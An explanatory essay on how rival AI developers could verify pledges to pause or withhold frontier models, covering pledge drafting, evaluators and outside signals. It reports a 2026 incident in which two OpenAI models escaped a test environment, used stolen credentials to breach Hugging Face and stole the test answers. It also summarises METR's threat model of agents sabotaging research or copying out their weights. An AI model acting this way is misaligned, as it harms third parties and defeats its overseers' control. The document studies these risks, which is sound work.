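# How rival AI developers could verify that a risky system is being withheld

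## Why rivals need to check each other's restraint

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has merged with his AI company xAI. In 2026, leaders at several of them began to argue that the industry may need to slow down, or to hold back particular systems until somebody knows how to make them safe. But these companies compete for the same customers and investors, and one that holds back alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Joint restraint therefore depends on each company being able to find out what the others are doing.

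Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping a commitment, without relying on its word alone. This is difficult with AI because most of the evidence is inside the rival's own offices and data centres, and because "holding back" a system can mean several things. A company may decline to release the system, to use it internally, or to use it for a specific purpose such as AI research, and it can do any one of these without the others.

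### From training to release

Engineers train a model by running a very large number of chips, often for months, to adjust the numbers inside a program until it performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Staff then test what the model can do, including whether it can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's own staff or automated systems may start using the model while those tests are still going on, which is called internal deployment. The developer may then give limited access to selected customers or officials, and may finally make the model available to ordinary customers or the public, which is called general release.

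Many models never reach full public release. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers after US officials grew concerned about its capabilities. It also describes a research prototype that OpenAI was testing internally but never meant to sell.

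An outsider can therefore infer very little from a decision at one stage about the rest. A model that no customer can buy may still be writing code for its developer. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of its internal code. By early September OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day its people worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Some of that work goes into building more capable models, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. A company could keep a promise not to release a model and still gain from it the advantage its rivals fear most.

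A developer that takes a model off the market ends the risk from outside users, and one that stops running it internally ends the risk from internal use. But the weights still exist, and someone could steal them. This makes training the hardest step to reverse, and a pledge that covers only later steps leaves the risk of theft in place.

### Restraint that nobody can see

Suppose two developers each have a model that would greatly speed up their research, and each thinks that using it now would be dangerous. Each would prefer that they both wait. But each also thinks the worst result would be to wait alone, because it would lose customers and staff, and with them its influence over how the technology develops. If the two could watch each other, waiting would be fairly safe, because each could detect a breach by the other and respond.

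Without a way to check, each developer has to guess whether its rivals are holding back. A rival that releases no new product for six months may have locked its best model away or may be using it to build the next one, and the two look much the same from outside. Each side also knows that the other is guessing. A chief executive may trust that a competitor is sincere and still worry that it will break the pledge first, out of the same fear. Two companies that both want restraint can therefore end up racing, even if neither set out to cheat.

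Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Strictly, in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by breaking the agreement even when it is certain that the other will keep it. A company that would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too is in what game theorists call an assurance game. In an assurance game, good evidence about rivals provides most of what is needed to sustain restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence helps only if a breach has consequences, such as the others resuming work or a regulator imposing a fine. Executives who call for joint restraint describe themselves as being in an assurance game. Their critics tend to suspect a prisoner's dilemma, and it is quite possible that different companies are in different games.

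Late discovery makes both cases worse. If internal use speeds up research, the resulting lead can grow each month, and may already be substantial if a breach is discovered only after six months.

Lack of evidence also hurts a company that does behave well, because it cannot prove that it has. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown and bind everyone at once. After an internal test went badly wrong last July, for example, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and cut off researchers' access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced a pause in model training. These were real forms of withholding, at the internal stage and at the training stage, but rivals had only OpenAI's word for them when it announced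 them.

Rival AI developers have little history of taking one another's word. Ough (2026) recalls in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Musk co-founded OpenAI and is now a bitter critic of Altman, and that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast.

### Harm before release

Rivals can easily see each other's releases, but they also need to check what happens before release, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the clearest early argument for this in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like much of METR's own work, centred on tests before public release. METR compared this approach with crash-testing cars. Testing before release makes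 sense when the main danger is to customers or comes from what they do, but a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still on the developer's premises. METR described three ways this can happen.

The first risk is theft. Someone could steal the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model, and use them to do damage. Testing a model just before release does little to prevent this. The second risk is misuse by insiders. A few employees with sole access to a very capable system could use it for their own ends, and the public would not know that the system existed. The third is that the developer may lose control. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, might pursue aims that nobody gave it. It could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or persuade people to help it, and METR thought this could begin as early as training.

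METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, to secure their existing weights before building stronger models, and to disclose how they make such decisions, with better protection for whistleblowers. It conceded that tests before release are still necessary, because outside users can do plenty of harm. It also conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft, so the openness that would reassure the public or a competitor would reduce that protection.

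In January 2025 these risks were hypothetical. The July 2026 incident was a partial example. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the answers to the test they were taking. Axios names Modal Labs as a second victim. The incident supports METR's account of how control might fail, but it doesn't show how bad a failure would be, because one of the models was already on the market and the economic damage was small. It also provides no evidence about theft of weights or misuse by staff. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a developer can be that slow to learn what its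 internal systems are doing, a competitor has little hope of finding out without help.

### How the question became practical in 2026

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposed a scheme in which AI developers would pause together when tests of a model revealed dangerous capabilities. It drew on a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. For the next three years, few company leaders backed such schemes.

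That changed over the summer of 2026. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country would slow down alone and that the tools for doing it together did not exist.

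The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later 1,386. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Support among staff was uneven. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a launch tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

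Some signatories were already thinking about evidence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness inside the United States about training and internal deployment, and then build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing mechanisms without waiting for the government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was far too soft. He doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest.

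Schulman's suggestion soon had political support. On September 3 the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The five state legislators called on the companies to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They presented it as a response to the speed of events and said explicitly that it could not replace government action. They left the companies to work out what the framework would limit and who would verify it.

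Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the most detailed plan from the head of a frontier developer. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a similar but more capable group of agents might, within six to twelve months, be able to take over the internet. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, but he did not propose halting training.

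His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever the others did.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
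3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei calls the first step the key to "verifiability". It puts evaluators in place before companies have agreed on a limit for them to check. These evaluators can report on whether a company follows its own safety practices, but mutual restraint begins only with the second step, when several companies have made the same promise. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei concedes democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead their Chinese competitors. If they slow down more than that, the projects that have not slowed down pull ahead.

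The replies came within hours. Musk, whose company had been missing from the July letter, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction and said that the details needed work. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and he was the only one of the three to promise something that an outsider could later check. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same".

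He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic then took further voluntary measures in November, around the time of a second essay by Amodei, discussed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

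### Doubts about the companies

Plenty of people think AI companies are the wrong ones to lead a slowdown, some because they distrust the companies' motives. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes the confusion when a company warns of catastrophe and seeks investors in the same week. The investors David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, and Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know their talk of slowing down had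 been an attempt to capture the regulators.

Much of this is a reason to want verification. If the slowdown is a pretence, someone who can see internal deployment is well placed to expose it, and the result of Sacks's dare will be unclear unless someone can tell whether the companies took it up. Verification doesn't resolve the complaint about a frozen lead, because even a perfectly verified pledge could still be unfair if the leading companies wrote it to suit themselves.

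Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to believe that Amodei means what he says, but objects to an industry policing itself. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the embedded evaluators, sit inside banks because the government requires it and can levy ruinous fines. Without that government power, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He also asks who will pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in it.

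The problem is worse for rivals than for the public, because a competitor also has to trust the evaluator. Critics already point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and Olson reports that industry sceptics think these ties would rule METR out as an evaluator for Anthropic's competitors. If OpenAI or SpaceX did not trust the evaluator, even an honest report would leave them about as uncertain as before.

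The two camps are closer on government than their tone suggests. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too, and Wolfe holds that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should decide the pace. They disagree about what to do before any such law exists. Bores and colleagues think that AI is likely to move faster than legislatures can, and that a voluntary framework is better than nothing. Karpf thinks an industry that designs its own monitoring will end up shaping the law as well. His warning about capture is persuasive where a company can choose, pay and dismiss its own evaluators, but less so where competitors have a say in the choice, since a rival has good reason to object to an evaluator who would go easy on the company.

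## Writing a pledge that can be checked

When Anthropic first called for a way to pause jointly, in June 2026, it said that the companies would have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company was still working out "if or how" Amodei's ideas on pacing could become policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gave more specific terms. It outlined a federal law and described steps that Anthropic had taken by itself.

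For an outsider to be able to check a pledge, it must specify which system it covers, what the company may not do with that system, what starts and ends the restraint, how long it lasts, which uses are exempt, and what counts as a breach. If the pledge leaves any of these open, even an evaluator who can read all the company's logs may be unable to tell whether the company kept it.

### The model and its relatives

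The simplest pledge covers a single named model, and a developer can easily get around it. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. A developer that has promised not to use one checkpoint could train for another week and use the next. It could also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, and rename it. Or it could use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the original's answers to millions of questions. The smaller model may pick up much of what made the larger one worth withholding.

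A better pledge also covers descendants, meaning every model whose training started from the withheld weights or used the withheld model's output. An auditor with good training records can check the starting weights fairly easily, because each run has to load them from somewhere. Output is harder to trace. At a company where AI writes most of the code, a model's work soon ends up in many places, including later models' training data. A clause covering all of it would be unworkable, so the parties would probably have to limit the clause to output generated to train another model. The auditor would then have to establish what the person who generated it intended.

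The alternative is to define the system by what it can do. This covers renamed copies, but someone has to measure capability, and the parties have to agree on the tests beforehand. A company could also improve its model in small steps, none of which looks like much of an advance by itself.

### What the company may not do

General release is the easiest act to check, because anyone can try to buy the product. Limited access is harder to check, since the selected customers may have signed confidentiality agreements. A large training run occupies so many chips for so long that it leaves traces in computing and power records. Internal use shows up mainly in the developer's own logs. If the pledge rules out only one kind of internal use, such as AI research, an auditor also has to find out what each computing job was for.

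A total ban on internal use is much easier to check than a partial one, because any sign of activity is a breach. Once staff may use the model for some things, the auditor has to sort permitted work from forbidden work, and Amodei describes AI's part in building new AI as a broad spectrum. It runs from mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have had models do for years, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding.

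News coverage of Amodei's essay showed how easily people confuse these acts. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on a pause in general release but described it as lasting six weeks. Six weeks was how long Anthropic had put off a training run, which was a separate measure. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, wrote that Anthropic had paused development of its next frontier model, although its research was continuing. A rival that relied on either report would have looked for the wrong kind of breach.

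### Who judges the condition

Many developers already publish conditions under which they would hold a model back. These conditions appear in frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. xAI, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting deployment.

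The wording leaves much to the company's judgement. OpenAI pledged not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated". Amazon said its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards". Under each of these clauses, someone must judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. METR quotes threshold clauses from nine companies, and none of them gives that decision to an outsider. All twelve policies include some plan for accountability, which may involve a board or a third party, but an overseer who only reviews the company's decision has less power than one who makes it.

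A pledge is easier to check if it includes numbers. METR noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied more than most on scores from quantitative tests, which an outsider could in principle rerun. But xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, so a rival could not have accused it of a breach for ignoring them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is firmer and asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

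A company can assess its own work in a way that others could repeat. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the deadline and the comparison in advance, so an auditor with the same data could check the result.

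A company that writes its own conditions can also rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from hard commitments like this. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A reader replied that the old text had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

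Anthropic's old condition was clear, but it bound the company only until the company changed it. Companies that want to rely on each other's pledges therefore need to agree on how much notice a change requires, who has to consent, and whether the old terms still apply to models already in training.

Amodei's proposed law would take some of these judgements away from the companies. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. But changing who decides would not make that risk easier to measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block but expects the judgement calls to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak to settle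 them. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. It calls for developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each new capability threshold (quoted in Deutscher), but this leaves open what would be sufficient.

### Dates, exceptions and breaches

A fixed period is easy to check as long as everyone agrees on when it started. A promise to wait until a model is safe fits the purpose better, but somebody has to decide when the model is safe. A pledge can combine the two. For example, a company could promise to wait at least sixty days and not to release the model until a named evaluator confirms that it has passed a named set of tests. A longer wait gives auditors more time to discover a breach.

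The period should start with an event that leaves a record. The end of training is less definite than it sounds. After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, developers put the model through further rounds of training, and they may keep adjusting it after it is on sale.

Some exceptions are unavoidable, because a developer cannot find out what a model can do without running it. To test whether a model would speed up AI research, for example, staff have to give it some AI research to do, and they may learn something useful from the answers. Drafters can limit this problem by listing the permitted tests, capping the computing power and requiring the model to be kept on separate machines. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing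 clusters to protect its models from theft. The same arrangement would help an auditor, because there would be fewer points of access to monitor.

Small breaches will happen by accident. An automated system might call the withheld model for ten minutes before anyone notices, and if the penalty is the same as for a month of secret research, staff have a reason to keep quiet. The parties could require a company to report minor lapses within a few days and reserve serious penalties for long or concealed ones. They should also count missing logs and refused access as breaches, because otherwise a company that had cheated would have an incentive to lose its records.

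### The pause on general release

Amodei called Anthropic's measures first steps, which he hoped "to formalize over time", so reading them like contracts is a little unfair. But they are the most specific restraints a frontier developer has described, and a rival deciding whether to match them would have to read them closely.

He wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In the passage Johnson quotes, he said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

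Anthropic would be in breach if it put a new frontier model on general sale before its classifiers reached that standard. Everyone could see the launch, but the standard is whatever Anthropic believes is necessary, and the passage gives no test for it. The company could therefore end the pause at any time by announcing that the classifiers were good enough, and a rival could not show otherwise. The term "new frontier models" is also loose, because it doesn't settle whether a smaller or slightly improved model counts. The pause also allows limited access and internal use.

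Outsiders may soon be able to help check such a pledge. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic wrote the standard down and gave it to these evaluators before testing the improved classifiers, they could say whether the condition for ending the pause had been met.

Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. In that passage he did not name the model, date the delay or list the permitted uses. This restraint may have been more important than the release pause, because internal use can help advance research, but a competitor has even less information with which to check it.

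### The 14-day wait

For "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of ...", Anthropic will keep the model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full commitment, which Amodei described as an experiment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wait may grow longer, and that the commitment came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

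Anthropic would breach the pledge if somebody there, or one of its automated systems, used the new model for capability research on, say, day nine. The people who use the model could see the breach, and so could embedded evaluators if they could read the usage logs, but customers and competitors would not see it.

Several of the terms are too loose to test:

- **"After training".** The clock might start at the end of pretraining or only after the later rounds. Read literally, the wording does not stop staff from using a nearly finished checkpoint for research while training is still going on. If the clock starts early, the 14 days may also overlap with safety tests that Anthropic would have run anyway, and then the wait costs it very little.
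- **"Advances the frontier".** This could mean better than Anthropic's own best model or better than anyone's. A model might also be ahead in programming and behind in everything else.
- **"Research aimed at improving the capabilities".** Work that makes chips run faster helps to train the next model, and so does cleaning data or repairing a tool that researchers use. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, can also make them more useful. Two honest people could sort the same week's work differently.
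- **"Future AI models".** Improving a model that is already on sale might fall outside the ban, even if the same improvement goes into its successor.

The legal wait that Amodei proposes is longer, at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, developers could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. This rule is no tighter in some ways, because "significantly greater" may exempt more models than "advances the frontier" does, and an auditor would still have to decide which work enhances capabilities. The rest of the proposed law would make compliance easier to check. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, which would create a dated document. They would also have to admit embedded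 evaluators.

How much a waiting period delays AI development also depends on how much the pledge covers. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development with a mathematical model, and its median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study a later milestone, AI that far surpasses humans. They found delays of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being withheld. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If companies could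 exempt small improvements as not significant, the delay would presumably be shorter.

Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the loss of human control, for a total delay of 84 days. He also faults Amodei for adopting the longer wait only if competitors do the same. Two weeks does look very short as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Lifland sees some value in it as practice, which seems right for verification in particular. Anthropic's evaluators could spend one waiting period trying to distinguish capability research from other work, and publish how often they failed.

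### The delayed training run

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that its current models remain available. *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (Reuters, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it does not think its safety and security work has gone far enough by January.

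This is the easiest of the three measures to check, at least in part. If Anthropic started the run in December, it would be in breach. Its staff and evaluators would know, and the companies that supply its computing power might too. The six-week length of the delay is harder to check, because it depends on when in November Anthropic had intended to start. A company could announce a delay to a run that was never going to be ready on time, and nobody outside could tell. A promise not to start before a stated day in January would avoid this problem.

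The parties would also have to define which training runs the pledge covers. Developers often train smaller models to test ideas before committing to a large one, and they could do a lot of this during a delay. A pledge could limit the computing power used by any single run, and also the total used by all runs, so that nobody splits one large run into several small ones. Anthropic's condition for extending its delay is as loose as its condition for ending its release pause, because both depend on whether Anthropic is satisfied.

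Constantin reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a delay can reduce a company's lead while its research continues much as before. To judge how much Anthropic has given up, a rival needs to know what Anthropic's researchers are doing during the delay, which can't be learned from the start date of one run.

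According to Deutscher, OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model. This follows an earlier training pause, which Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The current delays would amount to mutual restraint only if each company told the other which run it has postponed, until when, and how large a run it may still carry out.

### A stricter version of the wait

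Most of the loose terms in the 14-day wait have fixes, though they make it more expensive. A stricter version might read like this:

1. The wait covers any checkpoint that beats the company's best deployed model on an agreed set of tests, and every model derived from it.
2. The 14 days begin when an outside evaluator records that training has finished. The company may not use earlier checkpoints for anything except training and testing.
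3. Until the wait ends, the model runs only on listed machines and only for listed safety and security tests. The company logs every session.
4. Any other use is a breach, whatever its purpose. So is a gap in the logs.
5. The company reports each breach to the evaluator within three days.

An evaluator could check these terms without judging the purpose of any work, except where a listed test doubles as research. But the company would also have to give up harmless uses of its best model, such as fixing bugs in its billing system. Companies may tolerate that for two weeks, but for 60 to 90 days they would probably push hard to bar only capability research, and evaluators would again have to judge the purpose of each piece of work.

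## What a rival can see from outside

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can read the other's logs. Each can buy the other's products, read its papers and follow the news about it. Satellite images and power records reveal something about how much computing a rival does, but little about which model it is running. The other outside signals vary a good deal in what they can prove:

| Signal | What it can prove | Grade |
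|---|---|---|
| Product release | The company has put this model on sale | Conclusive against a pledge not to release; the lack of a release is almost no evidence about internal use |
| Published test scores | The product on sale can do certain things, if outsiders can rerun the test | Strong for products, weak for internal models |
| Scientific result credited to an unreleased model | The result is real, and the company admits to using such a model | Strong on the fact of internal use, weak on how capable the model is |
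| Disclosed incident | The company was running a certain model by a certain date | Strong once the company admits it, but late and often vague |
| Statement by departing staff | Somebody with inside knowledge is worried | Weak unless it names a system and a use |
| Press leak | A model or an event exists, if the company confirms it | Weak to strong, depending on documents and confirmation |

### A release and the lack of one

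A rival can check on its own whether a developer has broken a pledge not to release a model. After a launch, the rival can buy access, run the agreed tests and publish the results. Nobody will dispute that the launch took place, but the strength of the proof depends on how well the pledge defines the system.

Test scores help rivals identify what the company has launched, but they can mislead because a score also depends on how long the model may work on each question and which tools it may use. A company can raise a score by paying for more computing time, without training anything new. If it publishes scores for a model that nobody outside can run, rivals cannot check them.

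The lack of a release is only weak evidence that a company has locked its new model away. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that the company has locked the model away and that it is secretly using it. The chance of no release in the next six months is 100% if the model is locked away and, say, 90% if the company is secretly using it. Six months without a release should then raise the rival's estimate that the model is locked away from 50% to only about 53%.

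Products also run late for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), based on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees, attributed delays at Google DeepMind partly to unhappy staff. A few weeks later OpenAI paused some of its work on its next model, Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Outsiders could tell the two delays apart only because Google's employees talked to reporters and OpenAI explained its pause.

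Some models never go on sale for reasons other than restraint. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A promise not to release Model 2 would therefore have required the company to give up almost nothing.

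### Six weeks with Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview shows how long a developer can use a model before rivals learn of it. Anthropic's staff could use a first early version from February 24, after a review of its alignment, according to the *System Card* (2026) published with the model's announcement. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes the interval as at least six weeks.

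Rivals found out a little sooner because Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post about Mythos in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store, as Fortune (2026) reported on March 26. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it the most capable model it had built. Even with this leak, a competitor relying on the news would have known nothing about Mythos for 30 days. During its early internal use, Anthropic's staff used Mythos quite broadly, often giving it more freedom and checking on it less often than with earlier models.

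If Anthropic's current 14-day wait had existed then and had started on February 24, it would have ended on March 10, more than two weeks before the leak and four weeks before the announcement. Anthropic could have used Mythos for capability research throughout the wait without its rivals knowing the model existed. A 60-day wait would have lasted until April 25, so rivals would at least have heard of the model before it ended.

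Six weeks isn't typical, and it may not be long. Outsiders know the starting date only because Anthropic published it, and Anthropic had a reason to write about Mythos because it was announcing the model. A company that never announces a model doesn't have that reason to publish a date.

Anthropic's scientific output would not have revealed Mythos either. That spring, OpenAI was advertising that an internal model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI #162*, Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic had so far not competed in mathematics, which he thought was a relative weak point for the company. A rival might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had little to show.

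### Results from models nobody can buy

By the autumn, both companies were publishing such results. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on September 8, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its new GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The problem, Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Because that work took nearly four days and Astra had gone on sale five days before the announcement, the stronger model was probably already at work when customers first got Astra.

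This announcement showed OpenAI's rivals that the company had a better model than the one it was selling and was running it on a large scale. If OpenAI had promised not to use that model at all, the announcement would have shown that it had broken its promise.

But rivals learned much less about how good the model was. Anyone can confirm the computer-checked proof, but the check doesn't show how many attempts it took. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent tries, and an automatic checker can discard the failures. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about a century of continuous work by one agent, and that much computing time can make a modest improvement in a model look like a large one.

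Human help can also lead a rival to misjudge a model's ability. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a rival that credited the whole proof to the model would overestimate the model.

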